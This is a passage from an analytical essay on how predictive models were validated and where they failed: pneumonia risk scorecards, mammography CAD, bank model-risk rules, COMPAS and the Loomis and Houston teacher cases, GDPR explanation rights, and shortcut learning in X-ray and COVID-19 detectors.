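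The researchers could have run a good check on how the network treated asthma by switching the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" for a range of patients and watching the predicted risk. But this kind of probe tests a suspicion somebody already has, and the researchers had got this one only from a readable model.

### The same patients, twenty years later

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the original datasets with a newer method. It covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and gave 46 inputs for each, from age and heart rate to X-ray findings. They kept the earlier division into 9,847 patients for fitting and 4,352 for testing. Their model has the form

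$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

where $E[y]$ is the predicted probability of death, $g$ converts it to log odds, and $\beta_0$ is a baseline. Each $f_j$ is a curve that gives a score for one input, and each $f_{ij}$ gives a score for a pair of inputs considered together. The method fits the single curves first, then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs by what they can add. Here it kept ten. The result works like a scorecard with curves in place of fixed points, and a doctor can look at every curve. The age curve, for example, contributes about −0.25 for patients under 50 and about +0.35 at 86. A total score of −2.2, baseline included, means a risk of about 10%, and one more point raises that to about 23%.

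| Model | AUC on the 4,352 test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single curves only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.857 |

Breiman had written that simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors. Here a model that people could read did slightly better than his random forests, and Cynthia Rudin later used results like this to argue for interpretable models in general. But the differences were small, and the test set probably contained fewer than 500 deaths, so chance could explain part of a gap of 0.01. The inputs were also 46 quantities that doctors already had names for, unlike the raw pixels of an image.

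The bigger gain was that the curves revealed suspicious patterns. Asthma lowered the predicted risk, as before, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The team of the 1990s had missed the last two because its rule learner had produced no rules about them. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, early and aggressive care, but thought it needed investigation. The strange shape of the heart-rate curve led them to discover that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero and none had a rate between 40 and 120. Apparently whoever compiled the data had entered every normal heart rate as zero.

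Doctors who see a bad curve can delete it from the finished model or redraw it so that asthma adds to the risk. Caruana warns against removing the asthma column from the data before fitting, presumably because related inputs such as wheezing would then absorb part of the pattern. Doctors who redraw the curve have to use their judgement to decide how high it should be, because the records contain few asthmatics who went without prompt treatment.

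Whether the asthma curve is a mistake depends on how the model is used. As Caruana points out, an insurer that wants to forecast deaths under ordinary care should leave it in. A held-out test compares a model's predictions with recorded outcomes, so the same score can justify the insurer's use but be very little help to a hospital deciding whom it can safely send home.

### Computer-aided mammography

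The pneumonia researchers held back an accurate model because they did not know how it would behave in use. American medicine took the opposite course with computer-aided detection (CAD) for breast screening. CAD programs mark suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, for the radiologist to check. The Food and Drug Administration approved the technology in 1998 after promising studies on test sets of mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, was paying for it by 2002, and radiologists used it for 74% of mammograms in 2008, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

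The first large study of its effect in ordinary practice appeared in April 2007. Joshua Fenton and colleagues linked surveys of 43 screening facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado to cancer registries. They had 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women between 1998 and 2002, and 2,351 of the women received a diagnosis of breast cancer within a year of screening. Seven facilities had started to use CAD during the period, so the researchers could compare results before and after at the same places:

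| At the seven facilities | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that radiologists flagged (sensitivity) | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Cancer-free mammograms that they cleared (specificity) | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Women they called back for more tests | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

Specificity fell, and callbacks and biopsies rose, by more than chance would explain. The rise in sensitivity could have been due to chance, and the number of cancers found hardly changed. Across all 43 facilities, after adjustment for differences between patients, radiologists and facilities, the AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. Announcing the study, the National Cancer Institute reported the researchers' estimate that for each additional woman whose cancer CAD revealed, 156 others had needless callbacks and 14 had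 unnecessary biopsies. Fenton regretted that the software had spread so widely before anyone was certain of its benefits.

The study was observational, and facilities chose whether to buy the software. The seven that did all bought the same product. They had used it for 18 months on average, so some radiologists may still have been learning to ignore its false marks. Only 156 women with cancer had mammograms read with CAD, too few to rule out a real improvement in sensitivity.

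Those doubts apply less to a larger study that Constance Lehman and colleagues published in 2015. It compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, between 2003 and 2009, by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Among the 107 radiologists who had worked both ways, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with CAD, although the margin of error was wide (0.29 to 0.97 times the odds without it). The study was also observational, but it included many more cancers, came after several more years of experience with the software, and found no benefit on any measure.

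A program could do well on test sets and achieve little in clinics partly because few screened women have cancer. In Fenton's data, fewer than six mammograms in 1,000 came from women with cancer. In 1,000 screenings, a program that marked 90% of cancers and wrongly marked 10% of healthy mammograms would mark about five women with cancer and 99 without. Test collections typically contain a much larger share of cancers, which makes the same program look far more useful. The outcome also depends on what radiologists do with the marks. They may call back women they would rightly have cleared, or look less closely at areas the program left unmarked. Testing the program alone measures neither effect. No trial randomly assigned women to screening with or without newer AI until the 2020s.

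### Rules for banks

American bank regulators did not accept a held-out test as sufficient. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers call SR 11-7. The guidance asked banks to document their models and have independent people check them. It covered any quantitative method that turns data into estimates, including models for granting credit. A third regulator, the FDIC, adopted it in 2017.

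The agencies wanted validation by staff who had not built the model, did not use it, and had no stake in whether it passed. These validators were to examine the model's reasoning and data, monitor it in use, and compare its forecasts with what actually happened. If they found defects too severe to fix, the bank was to reject the model. Banks were also to review each model at least once a year and investigate cases where employees overrode it, since frequent overrides may mean the model is failing. The documentation had to let someone unfamiliar with the model understand how it worked, its assumptions and its limits. A bank that bought a model had to ask the vendor for evidence of how it was developed and tested, and check the model against the bank's own results.

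The agencies considered held-out tests an important part of development but no substitute for back-testing, which compares forecasts with real outcomes from a period that the developers did not use. If a bank fits a model to loans from a boom and tests it on other loans from the same boom, the model can pass easily and then fail in a recession. The agencies warned that risk estimates can become too optimistic in good times and that validation is especially important then.

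This standard of evidence was more demanding than a test-set score, and it came years before most proposals for documenting machine-learning models. But the agencies designed it mainly to protect banks. They defined model risk as financial loss, poor decisions and damage to a bank's reputation. A model that wrongly refused creditworthy applicants would count as a problem insofar as it cost the bank money or got it into trouble. Only the bank and its examiners, whose findings are confidential, saw the validation reports. Applicants never saw them, and outsiders have had little chance to judge how well the system worked.

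Regulators have since loosened their guidance on model risk. In 2025 the OCC told smaller banks that they did not have to validate models every year. In April 2026 the agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a revised, non-binding version. The OCC also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve now expects the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies kept the comparison of forecasts with real outcomes and the principle of independent challenge, but dropped the annual review. They also weakened the wording on documentation, from a statement in 2011 that model risk management would be ineffective without adequate documentation to a statement that documentation "helps to support" it.

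The revised guidance left out generative AI and AI agents, which can act by themselves. In November the OCC (2026), which now calls artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", issued a framework to help its examiners assess those systems. It advises examiners to consider what could go wrong before how advanced the technology is, because a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. The framework mentions independent validation for uses with more serious consequences, but according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it does not set supervisory expectations for banks.

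## Secret risk scores and the legal right to an explanation, 2013 to 2026

American bank regulators expected banks to check the models they bought, but no regulator expected the same of courts, prisons and schools. In 2001 New York State began piloting COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a person will commit another crime, with people on probation. By 2010 it had introduced the tool everywhere except New York City. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reports that the state published no comprehensive evaluation until 2012. Wisconsin adopted COMPAS statewide in 2012 and by 2016 had not finished a study of how well it worked there. A 2013 review of 19 risk tools by Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh found that the validity of most had been tested in only one or two American studies, often by the tools' developers.

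Vendors could easily keep their formulas secret. Moore (2017) explains in *Trade Secrets and Algorithms as Barriers to Social Justice* that a patent applicant must describe the invention well enough for others in the field to make it, and that a mathematical formula does not qualify on its own. A trade secret needs no application and lasts as long as its owner takes reasonable care to protect it. An agency could therefore buy scores without receiving the method behind them. The Houston school district refused public-records requests for the formula it used to rate teachers, saying that the information belonged to the vendor and that the district did not have it.

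The law professor Frank Pasquale described the wider pattern in *The Black Box Society* (2015), mostly with examples from credit scoring, internet search and finance. He argued that firms keep outsiders ignorant by locking information away, by invoking laws and contracts that forbid disclosure, and by making whatever does get out needlessly complex. Firms and governments learn more and more about individuals, who learn very little about how anyone uses the information. Pasquale proposed "qualified transparency", in which regulators or other trusted experts see what the public cannot, much as de Laat later recommended. This requires an agency with the power and staff to inspect the systems, and no American agency had that job for the scores used in courts.

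### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections staff plan supervision and treatment. Its 137 items come from criminal records and a questionnaire, which covers topics such as whether a defendant's parent ever went to prison and how often the defendant got into fights at school. Race is not one of the items. The company, now called equivant, says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the items assess a person's needs and play no part in the risk scores. Those scores run from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

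In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected with a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included high COMPAS scores for pretrial, general and violent reoffending, and a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

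Loomis appealed, arguing that defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information and that he could not check the accuracy of a score whose weights Northpointe kept secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), pointing out that he could check the 21 answers about his criminal history printed in the report, such as the figure of 12 previous arrests. He could have caught a wrong number this way, but not found out how it affected his score.

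Because of the secrecy, the court could not establish some basic facts. Loomis believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it assessed everyone the same way and then compared men with other men. The court did not settle the question, but it approved the use of gender because it thought this made the scores more accurate. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the judges had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, and the court had refused it without giving a reason.

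The court did limit the use of the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS assessment has to list these limits and warn the judge that:

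- the developer has used trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment;
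- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

These warnings are accurate, but it is hard to see how a judge should use them. A judge who reads that the scores may be too high for minority defendants does not learn by how much. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) adds that a judge who doesn't know how much age or criminal record contributed to a score cannot sensibly adjust it for something the tool leaves out, such as a new drug treatment programme. The court could have required a Wisconsin validation study before COMPAS was used at sentencing, but it asked only for a notice that none existed. COMPAS still needs to be validated for each use. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a study at a New Mexico jail, notes that most earlier studies tested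 predictions of reoffending after release, although COMPAS also has a scale for misconduct in custody.

The trial judge had said that Loomis's sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the court accepted this. Another Wisconsin case suggests that the scores could affect sentences. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and a plea deal would have given him a year in the county jail. In 2013 Judge James Babler rejected the deal, said that Zilly's risk assessment was about as bad as it could be, and imposed two years in state prison. Angwin and colleagues report that one of the creators of COMPAS later testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. Babler then reduced the term to 18 months, saying he would probably have given that without the score.

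The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in June 2017. Idaho went further than Wisconsin in 2019, when it opened the records behind pretrial risk tools to public inspection and barred developers from claiming trade secrecy to withhold those records in court cases.

### Two correct answers about racial bias

Angwin and colleagues at the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published their investigation seven weeks before the Loomis decision. They could not see the formula, so they compared the scores with whether people were arrested again. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Under Florida's open-records law, the reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff of Broward County and kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial. They matched these people with court records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest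 within two years as reoffending. In a sample of 400 cases, they found wrong matches in about 4%.

The reporters' main comparison covered 7,214 people and counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk". Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score. The reporters concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

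Northpointe replied that a fair score should mean the same thing whatever a defendant's race. COMPAS scores largely met that test in ProPublica's own data, where 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with higher-risk scores reoffended. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp concluded in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown any racial bias in COMPAS.

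Both sets of figures can be right. Imagine two groups of 100 defendants and a score that is equally reliable for each:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a high score | 60 | 30 |
| Of these, reoffend | 36 (60%) | 18 (60%) |
| Defendants with a low score | 40 | 70 |
| Of these, reoffend | 12 (30%) | 21 (30%) |
| All who do not reoffend | 52 | 61 |
| Of these, had a high score | 24 (46%) | 12 (20%) |
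| All who reoffend | 48 | 39 |
| Of these, had a low score | 12 (25%) | 21 (54%) |

A high score means a 60% chance of reoffending in both groups, as Northpointe would want. But someone in group A who stays out of trouble is more than twice as likely to have had a high score as someone in group B who does. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the relationship in 2017:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-v}{v} \cdot (1-m)$$

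The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders who had high scores, and $m$ is the share of reoffenders who had low scores. The share of the whole group that reoffends is $p$, and the share of people with high scores who reoffend is $v$. These are related by FPR = $\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times (1-m)$, which for group A gives 0.48/0.52 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.75, or 0.46. If $v$ is the same for two groups but $p$ differs, then FPR or $m$ has to differ too, unless the score is perfect. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016. The county could raise the cut-off for group A to reduce its false positives, but then a high score would mean a greater risk in group A than in group B. Even with better statistics, someone would have to decide which kind of equality matters more.

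The dispute about fairness drew attention away from the predictions' modest accuracy. When ProPublica compared pairs of defendants, the one who reoffended had the higher score about 64% of the time, or 66% on the full ten-point scale. Northpointe had called 70% satisfactory in its own study. Both sides also measured crime by arrests. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, rearrest rates are misleading, and so is a score that predicts them well.

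ProPublica also made a mistake in preparing its data. When it could not follow people for a full two years, it dropped those who had not reoffended but kept those who had. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that this inflated the overall rate of reoffending by about a quarter. The mistake hardly affected the error rates in ProPublica's headline finding, because these are calculated separately for reoffenders and non-reoffenders. But it raised the share of high scorers who appeared to reoffend, the figure Northpointe relied on. Other researchers could find the mistake because ProPublica had published its data and code.

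### What outsiders got wrong about age

ProPublica also reported that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher-risk score than white defendants of the same sex and age group with similar criminal histories and the same later conduct. This finding depended on a guess about how the formula used age. The reporters sorted defendants into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. If the score falls steeply with age among the young, a 19-year-old will score higher than a 24-year-old with the same record, but the analysis treats them as the same age. If the black defendants in that band are also younger on average, some of the effect of age will look like an effect of race.

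Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to work out how COMPAS really uses age. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives this formula for the violent reoffending score, which can be written as

$$\text{raw score} = -w_1 a - w_2 f + w_3 V + w_4 E + w_5 N$$

where $a$ is the defendant's age, $f$ is age at first arrest, and $V$, $E$ and $N$ are subscales for history of violence, problems with work and education, and past failures to comply with supervision. Northpointe does not disclose the weights $w_1$ to $w_5$. At any given age, the lowest possible score should belong to someone whose first arrest has only just happened and who has the lowest value on every subscale. Only age affects the differences between such people, so if the formula is correct, their scores should fall along a straight line as age rises. Rudin and colleagues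 plotted the lowest scores in the Broward County data and found that they followed a curve.

After subtracting the age curve from the scores, Rudin and colleagues found that what remained did not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history. They also showed that a model using only age would be as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's standard. This undermines ProPublica's 45% figure, but it does not prove that COMPAS treats the races alike. They had none of the questionnaire's items on work, education or drug use, and they acknowledge that only the company could confirm their reconstruction.

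Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for the company that the guide's description was informal and written for practitioners, and that how COMPAS transforms its variables was beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues responded that the description was an equation, and that a practitioner or reporter could easily read it as they had. The company seems to have conceded Rudin and colleagues' main point, that age may enter the score in a nonlinear way. Jackson and Mendoza also wrote that every agency using the tool has full access to its variables, logic and scoring. If so, it is odd that Wisconsin's lawyers could not explain COMPAS to the state's highest court, and the agencies' access would still not have helped Loomis. By 2020, according to Rudin and colleagues, the company was trying to make the model public under a patent.

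Rudin and colleagues doubt that courts need a secret formula. One published alternative predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They do not recommend this rule, but they report that models this simple predict about as well as complicated ones. A defendant could see at once that the rule treats young men differently from young women, and object.

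### Teachers in Houston

From 2011 the Houston school district rated many teachers partly with EVAAS, a system licensed from the software company SAS. EVAAS compares the progress of a teacher's pupils on standardised tests with the average progress across Texas. SAS divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and uses the resulting score to give the teacher one of five ratings. A teacher who scores −2.01 gets the lowest rating and one who scores −1.99 gets the next lowest, but an expert for the teachers said the two scores were not meaningfully different. In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

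The teachers' union and nine teachers sued the district. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed one of their claims to go forward, that the district denied them due process by giving them no real chance to challenge their scores. The district admitted that it did not check the scores itself or pay anyone else to, and that teachers could not reproduce them. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code.

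A typing error or a fault in the code could make a score wrong, but the district had told teachers that it would not recalculate individual scores. Recalculating one would have meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might have changed every other teacher's score. Smith noted that a teacher would therefore need everyone's data to be sure that her own score was right.

Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The urine samples no longer existed, and an appeals court held that the controllers should have had a chance to test them independently. Smith thought teachers had the same right to test their scores, but did not order SAS to reveal its formula. He wrote that when a public agency makes high-stakes decisions with a secret algorithm incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave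 the trade secret intact.

Loomis had made a similar complaint and lost, probably because the score played a smaller part in his case. His judge said the sentence would have been the same without it, whereas Houston had made low scores an official ground for not renewing a contract and tracked how many low scorers left.

The teachers' victory was limited. Smith used "accuracy" to mean that SAS had calculated a score correctly, by its own method and from the right data, not that the score measured good teaching. Education Week (2017) reported the concern that the method put teachers of high-achieving pupils and of pupils still learning English at risk of lower scores. Smith dismissed the claim that the system was irrational, because the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". Under this ruling, a teacher could get the right to check the calculation and still lose her job over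 a correctly calculated score that was a poor measure of her teaching.

The two sides settled the case before trial. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores while the teachers had no way to test or challenge them independently. The district also paid $237,000 in legal costs. It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

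### The European argument over a right to explanation

Loomis and the teachers had to rely on general constitutional rights. American credit applicants had a specific right to reasons, and from 2018 Europeans had the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 allows a machine alone to make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The words "explanation of the decision" appear only in Recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble.

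In 2016, two years before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that it would effectively create a right to explanation. They argued that an adequate explanation would at least have to show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that someone could find out whether belonging to a minority made an applicant less likely to get a loan.

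Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in a 2017 article that no such right existed. They argued that the binding articles require a firm only to describe how its system works in general, not to explain a particular decision. Articles 13 and 14 apply when the firm collects the data, before there is a decision to explain, and Article 15 uses the same wording. Earlier drafts had put a right to an explanation in the binding text, but the legislators removed it. Wachter and colleagues also warned that firms might escape Article 22 altogether by giving a person a nominal part in the decision.

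Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered in the same year that a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" is a right to explanation, whatever one calls it. They thought the information had to be meaningful to the person receiving it and sufficient for her to use other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also rejected the sharp division between explaining a system and explaining a decision, since anyone who knows how a fixed model treats its inputs, and knows her own inputs, can work out her result. This is true of a scorecard, but a refused applicant given the 4,000 pages of weights from the earlier example could confirm that the network had refused her and still not know why.

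### Counterfactual explanations

In 2018, Wachter and Mittelstadt, now with the computer scientist Chris Russell, proposed telling people about a small change to their data that would have led to a different decision. A firm can give this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, without disclosing its model.

Suppose a lender gives one point for every €1,000 of annual income and four for every year in the current job, subtracts ten for every missed payment, and requires 50 points for a loan. An applicant who earns €34,000, has been in her job for three years and has missed two payments gets 34 + 12 − 20 = 26. She would have got the loan with an income of €58,000, or with nine years in her job. With no missed payments she would have scored 46, so she would also have needed another €4,000 of income.

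To choose among the possible answers, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell look for the one closest to the applicant's actual situation. They measure distance by

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{m_k}$$

where $x_k$ is her value for input $k$, $x'_k$ is the changed value, and $m_k$ is the median distance of people's values from the median person's. Dividing by $m_k$ makes it possible to compare euros with years. If $m_k$ is €12,000 for income, four years for time in the job and one for missed payments, the distances are:

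| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| Income of €58,000 | 24/12 = 2.0 |
| Nine years in the job | 6/4 = 1.5 |
| No missed payments and an income of €38,000 | 2/1 + 4/12 = 2.3 |

The lender would tell her that she would have got the loan with nine years in her job. If incomes in the reference population varied more, so that the figure for income was €20,000, the distance for higher income would fall to 1.2 and the lender would tell her instead that she would have got the loan with a higher income. The explanation depends on whom the lender compares her with, as it does with the baselines for credit refusals. For a network, a computer can search for the nearest change by adjusting the inputs and checking the output.

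An applicant given a counterfactual learns what would have been enough, which she can't learn from the American list of principal reasons. It may still be poor advice, because she can't acquire six years in a job by next month, and if she waits, her income will probably change and the lender may have a new model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggested giving people several counterfactuals for this reason. None of them would show whether the rule was sound or lawful, and the applicant would have to trust the lender that they were true.

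### The rulings of 2023 and 2025

In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled in OQ's case that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". The agency then comes under Article 22 and must give the person information about the logic. SCHUFA had argued that its clients made the decisions. If the court had agreed, OQ could not have got an explanation from SCHUFA or from the lender, which had none to give. The court left it to the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised this kind of scoring.

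In February 2025, the court ruled on what that information must contain, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because of the agency's automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation.

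A firm that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This resembles Pasquale's qualified transparency. The ruling largely vindicates Selbst and Powles, since the court found a right to explanation in the binding text of Article 15. In 2025 SCHUFA announced a new score that adds up points for 12 criteria, so that consumers can calculate it themselves.

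The right in the GDPR still applies only when a decision is automated, or when a lender relies heavily on an automated score. Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act also covers decisions made by a person, if they are based on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk. The list includes many systems used for credit, hiring, education, welfare and courts. Someone who believes that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that made it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

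Article 86 of the AI Act was due to apply from August 2026, but that year both the Act and the GDPR were up for revision under proposals the European Commission had published in November 2025. One would postpone the rules for the listed high-risk systems to December 2027 at the latest. Because the postponed rules include those that define which systems are high-risk, Article 86 would probably have little effect until then. The other proposal would amend the GDPR so that a firm could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even when a person could have made it. It would also let firms refuse requests for personal data, or charge for them, if people abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. This could make it harder for a rejected applicant to get the information as evidence for a lawsuit.

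## Failures that test accuracy had hidden, 2017 to 2022

Researchers retested models that had done well on held-out tests. Some did much worse at a new hospital. Others remained accurate but predicted something other than what they were meant to predict.

### X-rays that gave away their hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from the NIH Clinical Center (an American government research hospital), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's labels also counted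 cases in which a radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility.

One network learned from Mount Sinai and NIH images together, and the researchers kept the Indiana images for external validation:

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH combined | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did better on the combined images than on either hospital's images alone because anyone who can tell the two hospitals apart can do well on the combined test. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. Suppose someone ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image. Given one random image with pneumonia and one without, this ranking orders them correctly about 73% of the time. In another 25% of pairs,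 both images come from the same hospital, and a coin toss gets half of those right, for an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this on their test set and got 0.861.

A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH test images. It could use a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

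To test whether the pneumonia networks used the hospital as a shortcut, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split between the hospitals varied. With equal rates at both, the AUC was 0.739 on the combined test and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the combined test and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This experiment is much better evidence of a shortcut than the drop in the first table, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images and the 0.815 could easily have been 0.75 or 0.88. Networks trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at that hospital.

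Comparing pneumonia rates across the hospitals would have raised the suspicion, and scoring the network separately on each hospital's images would have confirmed it, without anyone looking inside the network. The same problem can arise when a developer uses data from only one hospital. Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart every time. The researchers learned about the scanners only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand.

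External validation can miss a shortcut that works at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which shows up on later X-rays. A network that has learned to detect the tubes could pass a test at any hospital and still miss new patients who do not yet have a tube.

### COVID-19 detectors

Many early COVID-19 detectors had an even worse version of the Mount Sinai problem. Their developers took all the positive X-rays from one collection and all the negatives from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the answer perfectly. For *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built detectors in the same way, using 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific articles and from websites, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. DeGrave told Physics World (*Machine-learning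 models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*) that they had to build their own because research teams had published directions for making their models instead of the trained models.

The researchers also trained detectors on a second dataset, from the Valencia region of Spain, and tested each kind of detector on the dataset it had not been trained on. Both kinds had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from their own dataset, but the AUC fell to 0.76 for one kind and 0.70 for the other when the datasets were swapped.

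DeGrave and colleagues then used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also pointed to left-right markers, image corners and the position of the shoulders. To check the effect of the markers, the researchers swapped them between images. In one example, giving a negative X-ray the marker from a positive one raised the predicted chance of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. Random patches of the same size almost always had less effect.

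DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should require explanation tools before they use such models, partly because some shortcuts, such as differences in how patients were positioned, worked in both datasets. Even the lower external scores may therefore have been too high. The maps were useful for finding out which shortcuts the detectors used, but a written record of where the images came from would have been enough to reject the test results before anyone trained a network. Researchers can also check a dataset directly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to detect only differences in sharpness or contrast. They could separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other kinds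 of shortcuts.

Researchers also rushed out COVID-19 models other than X-ray detectors. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, reviewed 66 models published by 7 April 2020. They rated all of them at high or unclear risk of bias and recommended none for use, even though some had published AUCs of 0.99. One detector got 0.996 on what its developers considered an external validation, but the patients with COVID-19 were Chinese and those without it were American. A model for predicting severe illness in children had a perfect score, but its developers had tested it on the same 105 children they had fitted it to, only eight of whom were severely ill.

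The reviewers found these faults by reading the papers, most of which did not describe the patients or explain what the model was for. There was only a little improvement by the review's last update, which concentrated on models that predict the course of the disease. Of 606 such models, 29 had a low risk of bias.

### Leakage

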